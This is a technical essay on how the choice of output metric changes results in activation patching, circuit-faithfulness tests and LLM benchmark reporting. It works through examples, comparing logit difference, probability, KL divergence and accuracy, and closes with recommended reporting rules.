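A good reason for using logit difference comes from the way a transformer adds things up. The residual stream is a sum of component outputs h₁, h₂ and so on, and each logit is the dot product of its final state with the token's vector u. The logit difference between the correct token c and the wrong token w is therefore also a sum:

Δ ≈ Σ hₖ · (u(c) − u(w)).

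The sum is approximate because the model rescales the residual stream just before computing the logits. If a head always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1, it adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary" whatever the other heads do, but its effect on probability depends on how likely "Mary" already was. The formula covers only what a component adds directly to the output. Patching a component also changes what later components do, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that "backup" heads may partly compensate for a disabled head.

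The subtraction also cancels boosts that both answers share, so a head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change the difference. Zhang and Nanda point out that such a head could look like part of the mechanism that chooses between the two people if the metric is probability.

The main drawback of the logit difference is that a patch can look successful when it has only broken the model. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. Breaking the model lowers that probability and so raises the logit difference. In the toy example, a patch that made all tokens equally likely would move the difference from −2 to 0, an effect of 50 per cent, which is the same as for the genuine patch in the table above. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the same patch would give Paris a probability of 0.00002, which immediately shows that something has gone wrong. Heimersheim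 and Nanda count resistance to this false positive as an advantage of probability and log-probability.

The simplest safeguard is to report the two answers separately. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives the log-probabilities of the clean and corrupted answers alongside the logit difference, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 160 pairs of prompts. If the corrupted answer's log-probability falls and the clean answer's doesn't rise, the patch may only have done damage. The study also resamples the prompt pairs to get a confidence interval for each layer, although it doesn't correct for testing 36 layers at once.

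Another safeguard is to require a minimum total probability for the two answers. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) studied prompts that tell a model to output "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise. They count a changed answer only if "dog" and "cat" have a combined probability of at least 0.30. As a check, they patched in random vectors of the same size as real activations. Under this rule, only about 2 per cent of these patches counted as changing the answer, and they report that the rule removed apparent changes caused by a collapse of the output.

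Logit difference also needs a suitable wrong answer, which is harder to choose when there are many. In the task with years, Zhang and Nanda subtract the summed logits of all earlier years from those of all later years. For 1745 there are 54 later two-digit endings and 45 earlier ones. A head that added 1 to the logit of every ending would therefore raise the score by 9 without making the model prefer later years. Using the mean logit of each group would fix this.

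*Beyond Patching* (2026) reports a probability difference for such tasks as well, which is the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones. It recommends this score for comparing prompts that differ in total probability, but the formula suggests the opposite. If the two groups together hold a probability of S, and the valid endings have a share q of that, the score is

S × q − S × (1 − q) = S × (2q − 1).

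Halving S halves the score even if the model's preference between the groups stays the same. But the score always lies between −1 and 1, so a few extreme prompts can't dominate the average.

For four-option questions, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct option's logit with the mean change over all four options. This metric also detects components that help by lowering the wrong options. But a given drop in a wrong option's logit counts the same whether that option was a close rival or one the model would never have chosen. The study therefore benefits from also measuring whether the patch makes the correct option's logit the highest of the four.

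### Half the effect or almost none

A patch can change the logits a lot without changing the answer. Researchers disagree about whether such a patch counts as a success, mainly over patches that copy only part of a component's output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked in GPT-2 Small for the signal that records whether the repeated name in a sentence came first or second. They took pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of "Mary" and "John" at the start, and copied the signal from one to the other. If they had found the right signal, the model should then give the repeated name, "John", even though "Mary" is correct in both sentences.

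Instead of overwriting a whole activation, they changed it along a single direction v:

new activation = old activation + (s − o) × v,

where s and o are the positions of the source and the original activation along v. They used an optimisation method to find the direction with the greatest effect on the answer. They then scored each patch in two ways. The graded score is the proportional fall in logit difference, 1 − Δ(patched)/Δ(original), which reaches 100 per cent when the model no longer prefers either name. The all-or-nothing score, interchange accuracy, is the share of cases in which the model now predicts the wrong name.

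| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The result in the second row could count as a substantial finding or a failure, depending on which column is used. Makelov and colleagues prefer the graded score because several components often carry the same signal. If three of them each removed 46.7 per cent of the logit difference, together they would reverse it, even though each alone would change few answers.

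Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reran the experiment and got almost the same interchange accuracies, about 70 per cent for the residual stream and 4 per cent for the MLP layer. They read the 4 per cent as a failure to find any relevant structure. They object that the graded score can be large even when a patch barely changes the model's output. If "Mary" and "John" share all the probability and a patch lowers "Mary" from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, from 0.02 to 0.01.

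That warning about ratios is sound, but it doesn't fit this experiment well. The original logit difference averaged about 3.5, which makes "Mary" 33 times as likely as "John". Reducing it by 46.7 per cent leaves "Mary" only 6.5 times as likely, which is a large change even though the answer stays the same. The warning matters more for individual prompts with an original difference near zero, because a few of them can dominate an average of ratios. Dividing the average fall by the average original difference avoids this.

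The average fall can also mislead about how often a patch makes the model prefer the wrong name. Makelov and colleagues say that a fall of more than 100 per cent means the patch does so more often than not. But a third direction they tested, derived from the attention of the name movers, scored 111.5 per cent with an interchange accuracy of only 45.1 per cent. Either a minority of very large falls raised the average, or the model sometimes preferred a third word to both names.

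Makelov and colleagues also cared about the 46.7 per cent because they think this direction is an illusion. Their reason is that copying the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the correct answer, while copying one direction within it had a large effect the other way. A tiny network shows how this can happen. For an input x, its three internal units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit doesn't affect the output and the second is always 0, so normally only the third determines the output. With an input of 1, the units hold (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Patching from an input of 5 along an equal mix of the first two units gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the patch didn't change the third unit.

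To test for this in GPT-2, they removed the part of each direction that can't affect the output. Patching along the MLP direction then reduced the logit difference by 13.5 per cent, down from 46.7 per cent before the removal. For the residual-stream direction, the reduction only went from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent. Wu and colleagues reply that the test can reject a genuine signal. In the tiny network, patching the third unit from an input of 5 gives the correct output of 5, but after the same removal the output is only 1.8. They see the disputed directions as real facts about how networks represent information and reject the word "illusion".

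The graded score is better for searching for one contributor among many, and interchange accuracy is better for testing whether the whole signal has been found. With either metric, detecting the suspicious MLP direction required comparing it with the whole layer.

### Larger and newer models

Zhang and Nanda's comparison of metrics covers models of up to 6 billion parameters. Later researchers have used logit difference on larger models. *A Implies B* (2024), for example, uses a rescaled version to find the attention heads behind simple logical deductions in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. This shows that the metric can be used on models of that size, but not what results probability would have given.

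Thavarasa and Sukumar report both a graded and an all-or-nothing score for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B. The graded score measures how far a patch moves the logit difference from its original value towards its value in the run the patch came from. That run usually favours the opposite answer, so the prediction changes at about 50 per cent, compared with 100 per cent on Makelov and colleagues' scale. In Gemma-3-12B, patching a group of ten heads scored 58 per cent and changed 91 per cent of the answers. The disputed MLP direction's 46.7 per cent would be only about 23 per cent on a scale where 100 means a full reversal. Two papers can therefore both report "about 50 per cent" for patches that affect the answer very differently.

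Patching every head in the same range of layers moved the logit difference by 9 per cent, far less than patching the chosen ten did. Some of the remaining heads presumably moved it in the opposite direction, as head 11.10 does in GPT-2 Small. The researchers also chose the ten for their effect on this score, which makes a high result more likely.

A perfect all-or-nothing score can also be misleading. In each of the three models, Thavarasa and Sukumar trained a small set of directions that switched the answer between "dog" and "cat" in 100 per cent of test cases. But the directions were tied to particular words, since they almost never switched the answer when the words were "fox" and "owl". The perfect score had made them look like the part of the network that chooses which answer the rule requires. Testing new answers revealed the problem, which no change of output metric on the original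 pair would have done.

The choice of metric made little difference in another 2026 study, *Weight Patching*. Sun, Zhang and colleagues looked for the components that make Llama-3.1-8B obey an instruction to write in capital letters. They gave the same prompt to the original model and its instruction-tuned version, and copied activations or weights from the tuned model into the original. One metric was the similarity of an internal state to a direction associated with following the instruction, and the other was KL divergence over the vocabulary. The maps of important components looked nearly identical under both, and the top 20 heads and top 200 neurons were largely the same.

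This is reassuring, but it covers one task in one model, and the text gives no figure for the overlap. The study also compares two continuous metrics that track a broad change in the model, so it doesn't show whether probability and logit difference would agree. Sun and colleagues' results depended far more on what they copied than on how they scored it. Copying activations mainly pointed to heads and neurons in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed to neurons in the early layers, and the two lists had little in common.

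## Does a circuit reproduce the model's behaviour?

Patching one component at a time identifies parts that affect a prediction, but it doesn't show that those parts are enough to produce it. To test this, researchers assemble the parts into a circuit, disable the rest of the network and measure how much of the behaviour is left. This score, called faithfulness, depends on the output metric, how researchers disable the rest of the network and how they average over prompts.

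### What faithfulness measures

A circuit consists of nodes, usually attention heads and MLP layers, and edges, the connections that carry one node's output to another node's input. For a task with one right answer and one named wrong answer, the usual formula is

faithfulness = Δ(circuit) / Δ(full model) × 100%,

where Δ is the logit difference. If the full model prefers the right answer, a score of 100 per cent means that the circuit prefers it equally strongly. A score above 100 per cent means that the circuit's preference is stronger, and a score below 0 means that it prefers the wrong answer.

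A circuit can score 100 per cent and still output the wrong word. Suppose "Mary", "John" and "the" are the only tokens:

| | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Mary" | 10 | 3 |
| Logit of "John" | 7 | 0 |
| Logit of "the" | 5 | 5 |
| Logit difference, Mary over John | 3 | 3 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Most likely token | Mary | the |

This circuit contains the parts of the model that choose between the two people, but not the parts that make a name likely at this point in the sentence. A score of 100 per cent is fair if a researcher claims only that the circuit makes this choice, but badly misleading if they claim that it produces the answer "Mary", as the probability of "Mary" shows.

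### The 87 per cent circuit, measured again

The circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small scored 87 per cent on the logit-difference metric in their own test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit and the metric but changed how they disabled the rest of the model.

The original test disabled whole nodes, so any node in the circuit could still send its output to every later node. Disabling single edges instead gave substantially higher scores. The original test also used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over other prompts, in this case similar sentences with three different names. Resample ablation, which takes the value from just one such prompt, gave lower scores, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.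 Ablating at every token position, instead of only at those the circuit specifies, also lowered scores.

Some settings gave scores above 100 per cent and others below 0. The median was well over 100 per cent for edges at specific token positions, which Miller and colleagues consider the closest match to the original hypothesis. The output metric stayed the same, so it can't explain these differences. The 87 per cent score is for the circuit under one way of testing it, and the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed all used different combinations of settings.

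The prompts matter too. Scores rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean activations, and they were higher when the correct name came second in the sentence ("When John and Mary…, John…") than when it came first. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows the same pattern in GPT-2 circuits found by an automatic method and limited to 5 per cent of the edges:

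| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness, correct name first | Faithfulness, correct name second |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name first | −0.12 | 0.20 |
| Correct name second | −0.25 | 0.12 |

Both circuits do better on prompts with the correct name second, even the circuit found on prompts with the correct name first. A single score for the task would therefore depend on the mix of prompts.

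### What disabling leaves in place

Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that differs between prompts. In the indirect-object test, all the replacement prompts also require a name as the next word, so the information that a name comes next can survive outside the circuit. Zero ablation, which sets activations to zero, removes that information too. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, and mean ablation if the goal is only to learn how the model chooses the name.

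The choice of ablation affects how much the output metric matters. Zero ablation is more likely than mean ablation to cause the toy circuit's failure, where "the" ranks above both names. Mean ablation would probably preserve the boost that both names share, so logit difference and probability should agree better.

The correct circuit can depend on the ablation method, as in a tiny network with known workings that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces the edge's value with one from another input, which changes nothing, so the edge isn't needed. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so the edge is needed. Earlier researchers had defined the true circuit by zero ablation, so three automatic search methods based on resampling seemed to miss part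 of it. When Miller and colleagues defined the circuit by resampling and had all three methods score edges, each method recovered it perfectly.

The ablation method can also change the floor of a metric. Another test measured how accurately Pythia-2.8B chose an athlete's sport from three options. Mean-ablating the whole model reduced accuracy to chance, about a third. Resampling reduced it to 0, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport and led the model to a wrong answer. The proposed circuit also scored 0 with resampling. This doesn't refute the researchers who proposed it, since they wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to have found the full circuit.

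### Averages over prompts

Even with every setting fixed, the indirect-object circuit's faithfulness varied widely from prompt to prompt. The interquartile range was as wide as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. These extreme values occur when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

They also make the order of averaging important. Kevin Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they divided for each prompt first and then averaged the percentages. Two prompts are enough to show the effect:

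| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |
| Ratio of the means | 2.05 | 1.75 | 85% |
| Mean of the ratios | | | 288% |

The ratio of the means is a weighted average of the two percentages, with the full model's logit differences as weights: (4 × 75% + 0.1 × 500%) / 4.1 = 85%. It is the safer summary because it gives little weight to prompt 2, where the model has almost no preference for the circuit to reproduce.

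The ratio of means can still hide large errors that cancel. If the full model's logit difference is 4 on both prompts and the circuit's is 7 on one and 1 on the other, the ratio of means is 100 per cent, although the circuit is off by 3 on each prompt. The average absolute error, 3 here, would reveal this. Prompts that the full model gets wrong cause a further problem for the mean of ratios. If the model prefers the wrong name by 0.5 and the circuit prefers the right one by 1, the circuit scores −200 per cent on that prompt, even though its answer is right.

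### Matching the model or performing the task

A circuit that leaves out GPT-2 Small's two harmful heads can favour "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. This is an advantage if the aim is to find the parts that help with the task, but an error if the aim is to explain what the model does. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use the word "faithfulness" for both aims and sometimes mix them in one study. Their MIB benchmark therefore scores circuits separately for each aim.

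Both scores start from a version of faithfulness that subtracts the logit difference left when the whole network is disabled:

f = (Δ(circuit) − Δ(empty)) / (Δ(full model) − Δ(empty)).

They then combine f over circuits of many sizes, where k is the share of edges that the circuit keeps:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, both from k = 0 to 1.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) rises as the circuit more strongly prefers the right answer, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's preference departs from the full model's in either direction, so 0 is best. The benchmark estimates both from circuits of ten sizes, ranging from 0.1 per cent of the edges to the whole network.

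Suppose three search methods find circuits with the same f at every size:

| f at every size | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The third method is the best by CPR and the worst by CMD. If no circuit scored above 1, CMD would equal 1 − CPR, and the two scores would always rank methods in the same order. So when both scores are computed on the same circuits, the rankings can differ only if some circuits score above 1, meaning that their preference is stronger than the full model's.

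EAP-IG-inputs had the best average on both scores across the benchmark's tasks. It is a form of edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge instead of patching the edges one by one. EAP-IG-inputs averages these gradients over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input.

On individual tasks, the order can change completely. One asks Llama-3.1 8B questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" with four lettered options. NAP, in the table below, makes the same kind of estimate as EAP for single neurons instead of edges:

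| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| NAP-IG | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| NAP | 1.69 | 0.32 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.79 | 0.13 |

The two neuron methods rank best by CPR and worst by CMD. A second test set gave the same result, though each set has only 50 questions.

Mueller and colleagues built different circuits for each score, so the change of score isn't the only cause of the different results. For CPR they kept the edges or neurons with the highest estimated effects, and for CMD those with the largest effects in either direction. The results also show that the circuits differ, because the CMD of any single set of circuits must be at least the distance between its CPR and 1. NAP-IG's CPR of 1.87 would require a CMD of at least 0.87, but the table gives 0.33. Isolating the effect of the metric would require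 scoring the same circuits both ways.

A later competition on the benchmark also had different leaders on the two scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team got the strongest CPR by averaging four methods' estimates. Another did especially well on CMD, partly by dropping edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. But the two entries have only three tests in common. The averaging method had the higher CPR on all three, while its CMD was worse by 0.01 on two and better by 0.04 on the third. These results are only weak evidence that the two aims need different search methods.

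*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) rejects CMD, arguing that it penalises a method for correctly finding harmful components. Suppose helpful heads add 5 to the logit difference and harmful heads subtract 2, for a total of 3. A small circuit with the harmful heads and one helpful head that adds 2 has a logit difference of 0, so its faithfulness is 0 even though all its parts matter. The objection is fair for small circuits, but a circuit with all the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones scores 167 per cent, so it describes the model poorly. The paper puts its CMD results in an appendix, whereas *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports only CMD for its own tests on the benchmark. Plotting f against circuit size would show where each method falls short of the full model or overshoots it.

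### Matching the whole output

CMD measures how well a circuit matches the model's preference between two answers, which is less than matching its whole output. The toy circuit that outputs "the" has a faithfulness of 100 per cent, so it would add nothing to CMD. KL divergence does detect the change. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an automatic agent to prune circuits, uses

f = 1 − KL(circuit) / KL(empty),

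where each KL divergence compares the full model's output with what remains after the cuts. The toy circuit has a KL divergence of 2.03. If cutting every edge leaves logits of 0 for both names and 5 for "the", the empty circuit has a KL divergence of 4.75. The toy circuit then scores 57 per cent instead of 100. This version of f can't exceed 100 per cent, because any departure from the full model counts against the circuit, including a stronger preference for the right answer.

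The metric should therefore follow from the claim about the circuit:

| Claim about the circuit | Metric | What the metric can miss |
|---|---|---|
| It explains the model's choice between two answers | Distance of f from 1, based on logit difference | A third token that overtakes both |
| It contains the parts that favour the right answer | Logit difference, higher is better | Harmful parts that the full model also uses |
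| It reproduces the whole prediction | KL divergence from the full model | Whether the change affects the task |
| It can do the task by itself | Top-1 accuracy, with the probability of the right answer | Whether it works in the same way as the full model |

Rounding errors can distort KL divergence when it is used to score a circuit's edges, because most edges have tiny effects. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* scored all 32,477 edges of GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. In 32-bit arithmetic, 19.3 per cent of the scores from PyTorch's calculation were negative or had an error above 10 per cent, but the top 1,000 edges were still correct. In 16-bit arithmetic (FP16), the rank correlation with the accurate scores fell to 0.74, although 96 per cent of the top 1,000 edges were still correct. Rounding is therefore most likely to affect which weak edges end up in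 a large circuit. Calculating the divergence directly from the logits removed these errors at both precisions.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports infinite KL divergences with Pythia-160M, because rounding had turned some probabilities into exact zeros. Its main results use differences in logits or probabilities instead. The experiments it ran with KL divergence led to qualitatively the same conclusions.

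### KL divergence and accuracy on the same circuits

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, scored the same circuits by KL divergence, by top-1, top-5 and top-10 accuracy, and by the probability of the correct token. They studied a copying task in which the model reads a random sequence such as A B C D, then some other tokens, then A B C again, and has to predict D. To see whether the model uses different circuits for rare and common tokens, they drew the tokens from four bands of frequency in the training text, plus a mixed control. They searched for a circuit three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The search removed an edge if doing so changed the output's KL divergence by less than a threshold.

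| Model | Edges kept | KL divergence | Model's top-1 accuracy | Circuit's top-1 accuracy | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.25 | 49.4% | 41.7% | 84% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.29 | 95.9% | 92.2% | 96% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.32 | 98.8% | 96.4% | 98% |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.52 | 98.7% | 93.1% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.56 | 97.9% | 87.9% | 90% |

The smallest model's circuits are the most faithful by KL divergence but the least faithful by the share of accuracy retained. The smallest model's uncertainty probably explains much of this. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 and the circuit swaps them, the answer changes but the KL divergence is only 0.003. The KL divergence is much larger, 0.46, if the circuit lowers the right token's probability from 0.99 to 0.60, even though the answer stays the same. The circuits also differ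 greatly in size, and a circuit that keeps almost a third of the edges can more easily stay close to the original output. The table therefore doesn't show that small models have more faithful circuits, even by KL divergence.

With top-1 accuracy as the metric, the method used to disable the rest of the network had a much larger effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges that all five conditions shared. When they kept only those edges, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model. When they also kept every other outgoing edge of the same nodes, accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.99, with the largest increase, 85 points, in Pythia-1.4B. In the indirect-object test, by contrast, disabling single edges gave higher scores than disabling whole nodes. The two studies used different tasks and metrics, so we can't assume the direction of this effect.

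Another result is a reason not to choose a search method from a benchmark that uses a different metric. EAP-IG is the type of method that had the best logit-difference scores on MIB, but here its circuits retained only 2 to 15 per cent of the four larger models' accuracy. Circuits of the same size retained 79 to 99 per cent when found by the slower search that tests edges one at a time. Bayat Makou and colleagues explain that choosing edges by their individual scores can leave a circuit with missing links. The switch from logit difference to top-1 accuracy may also contribute, but the studies differ in too many other ways to separate these causes.

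Different circuits can also score similarly well. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges found for a given frequency band appeared in all three searches. Yet across all five models, the circuits' accuracy on each other's test data was 99 to 102 per cent of their accuracy on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the different circuits carry out the same computation, and swapping internal activations between frequency bands in the full models supports this.

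Equal accuracy alone would be weak evidence for that conclusion. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on whether an item was right or wrong 78 to 93 per cent of the time, but circuits that are nearly always right often agree by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement between circuits from different frequency bands was only 0.15 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect. The circuits made about the same number of mistakes, but often on different items.

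## What a report of a per-token measurement should state

A benchmark score is hard to interpret without knowing how it was computed. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation standard from the Allen Institute for AI, collects published scores on ARC-Challenge. On one leaderboard, Llama2-13B scored 59.4 per cent and Llama3-8B scored 60.2, a gap of 0.8 points. In Meta's Llama 3 model card, the same two models scored 67.6 and 78.6, a gap of 11 points. Both sources put 25 worked examples in the prompt, but the leaderboard scored the text of each answer, while the model card scored the answer's letter.

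### Published guidance and further rules

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, gives advice for outside evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends defining what to measure before running anything, giving a reason for the metric, and scoring every model by the same criteria. It does not cover how to interpret the results.

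The US standards agency NIST released draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results, according to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to consider reporting item-level results as well as totals, and endorses its recommendations to release transcripts and qualify claims.

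These documents mainly cover benchmark scores in general, so they need some additions for per-token metrics. In the table, "published" marks rules from existing guidance, and "proposed" marks rules added here because of failures described in earlier sections.

| Rule | Failure it prevents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim that the metric is meant to support | A preference between two answers passes for knowledge of a fact | Published |
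| Give the formula, answer tokens, wrong answers and normalisation | Two papers use one name for different quantities | Published in general terms; token details proposed |
| Choose the main metric before seeing results | The most flattering metric becomes the main one | Proposed, extending published advice to define the target first |
| Add a second metric with different blind spots | A shared boost or a broken model goes unnoticed | Proposed |
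| Report chance level, floor and sample size | Guessing passes for weak ability | Published; floor proposed |
| State the order of averaging and show the spread over items | A few extreme items decide the result | Proposed |
| Compare models item by item, with an interval | Noise passes for progress | Published |
| Release log-probabilities for each item | Nobody can check another metric | Published for item results; log-probabilities proposed |
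| Say if the finding changes sign under another reasonable metric | Readers take a conditional result for a general one | Proposed |

### Details that change the score

A report should define its measurement exactly enough for someone else to get the same number. For example, a space before a letter usually makes it a different token, so OLMES puts a space before each option's letter in the prompt to match the expected answer.

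OLMES also specifies that when an answer's log-probability is divided by its number of characters, the count includes the space before the answer. This can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a four-letter answer has a log-probability of −1.0 and an eight-letter answer has −1.9. Without the space, the scores are −0.25 and −0.24, so the longer answer scores higher. With the space, they are −0.20 and −0.21, so the shorter one does.

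Gu and colleagues fixed one normalisation for each benchmark and used it for all models. This lowered scores by an average of 1.1 points or less on each of ten benchmarks, compared with picking the best normalisation for each model. They had chosen the normalisations partly by looking at the same 15 models, so the loss could be larger for new models, but there seems to be little to gain from adjusting the normalisation for each model.

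OLMES allows two forms of each question, scoring both the answer letters and the answer texts and keeping the higher result. This is a fair way to compare weak models that can't yet answer with a letter and stronger ones that can, and everyone knows the rule in advance. But the higher of two noisy scores is slightly too high on average. For a model guessing on 1,000 four-option questions, the excess is about 0.8 percentage points if the two scores vary independently. Publishing both scores lets readers take this into account.

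Researchers still disagree about the order of averaging, even for MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks. OLMES averages the questions within each of the 57 subjects and then averages the subjects. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call a plain average over all questions correct because the official script does it that way. They say the choice moves results by several points, while Gu and colleagues found that it usually makes little difference. The choice matters when large and small subjects differ in difficulty. If a model gets 60 per cent on a subject with 900 questions and 90 per cent on one with 100, its average is 63 per cent over questions and 75 per cent over subjects.

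### How uncertain is the difference?

Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the number of questions and a standard error with every score. When two models answer the same questions, the standard error of their difference is

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂),

where r is the correlation between their scores on individual items. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so r is usually positive, and comparing item by item gives a narrower interval than comparing two averages.

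The formula assumes independent items. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The same problem arises if a researcher writes 200 prompts by wording each of 50 facts in four ways. If the four scores for a fact are always identical, the true standard error is twice what the formula gives for 200 prompts.

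Miller also shows how to work out beforehand whether a test is large enough. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the item differences / δ².

In Miller's example, both models' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Miller gives the variance of their difference as 1/9 and concludes that detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. Under those assumptions the variance is 1/12 (1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24), so about 727 questions are enough. With 200 questions, the smallest detectable difference is 5.7 points. It rises to 12.8 points if the researcher draws one answer per question and marks it right or wrong, because sampling adds noise.

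A report should also state what kind of variation an error bar covers and whether it shows a standard deviation or a standard error. Both questions are in the author checklist included in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026). For 200 items, the standard deviation is about 14 times the standard error. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Probabilities read in a single pass involve no sampling, so the average over 200 given prompts is exact apart from rounding, and an interval around it expresses uncertainty about the wider population of similar prompts.

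A confidence interval calculated from one prompt wording doesn't account for changes in wording, which can matter far more. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Mistral-7B's accuracy varied by 50 points across four ways of asking about the sentiment of film reviews, and Phi-4-mini's varied by 8. With the 500 reviews used there, the 95% confidence interval for one wording is at most 4.4 points either way. A report based on one wording should limit its claim to that wording.

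### A filled-in example

Suppose a researcher compares two invented models, X and Y, on 200 prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On prompts of this kind, sampled at temperature 1, X gives the correct answer as its next token more often than Y |
| Prompts | 200 different facts drawn at random from a list of 5,000; one wording each |
| Answers | One token including the space before it (" Paris"), and one wrong answer of the same type (" Rome"), fixed before the run |
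| Main metric, chosen in advance | Mean p(c) over the full vocabulary: X 0.42, Y 0.36 |
| Difference, X minus Y | +0.06; 95% interval +0.03 to +0.09, item by item (r = 0.70); smallest detectable difference 0.05 |
| Second metric | Mean z(c) − z(w): X 2.1, Y 2.6; difference −0.5, interval −0.8 to −0.2 |
| Chance and floor | Forced choice: X 160 right, Y 170, chance 100; p(c) below 0.01 on 9 prompts for X and 14 for Y |
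| Averaging and spread | One score per prompt, then a plain mean; standard deviation of p(c) 0.30 for both models |
| Change of sign | Yes: X leads on probability, Y on logit difference |
| Data | Code, prompts and all log-probabilities for each prompt |

Mean probability is the right main metric for this claim because it equals the expected share of correct answers when the next token is sampled. The conclusion could read:

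> On prompts of this kind, X gives the correct answer a higher probability than Y does (0.42 against 0.36, 95% interval for the difference 0.03 to 0.09). The logit difference between the correct answer and the wrong one is larger for Y, so the higher probability does not show that X is better at telling them apart.

Concluding that X knows more facts than Y would go too far. The metrics disagree for the same reason as with the toy models A and B. X assigns the two listed answers a higher combined probability on average (0.55 against 0.45), but the correct answer's average share of that total is higher in Y (0.80 against 0.76).

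A researcher who had set out to test the choice between the two answers would have made logit difference the main metric. They would have to add their own caveat that Y's lead may only reflect more widely spread logits. That spread doesn't affect forced-choice accuracy, where Y got 20 items right that X got wrong and X got 10 right that Y got wrong. Y's accuracy is therefore 5 points higher, with an interval from −0.3 to 10.3. The researcher could fairly conclude that Y has the larger logit difference, but that 200 prompts are too few to settle whether it picks the right answer more often.

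Releasing a small table with the log-probabilities of both answers, the top token and the correct token's rank is enough to let others recompute every metric in the example. KL divergence needs the full distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and four bytes per number, 200 prompts take up 40 megabytes per model, which is easy to host. The International Network points out that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk that future models train on them. A researcher who keeps the text private can still publish the numbers under item codes.

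### Do more metrics make it easier to pick a favourable one?

If two models are equally good and a researcher tests five unrelated metrics at the 5 per cent level, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one shows a significant difference (less if the metrics overlap). Developers also have a strong incentive to report selectively. Biderman and colleagues describe evaluations as advertisements and say that developers are under pressure to choose favourable tasks and prompts.

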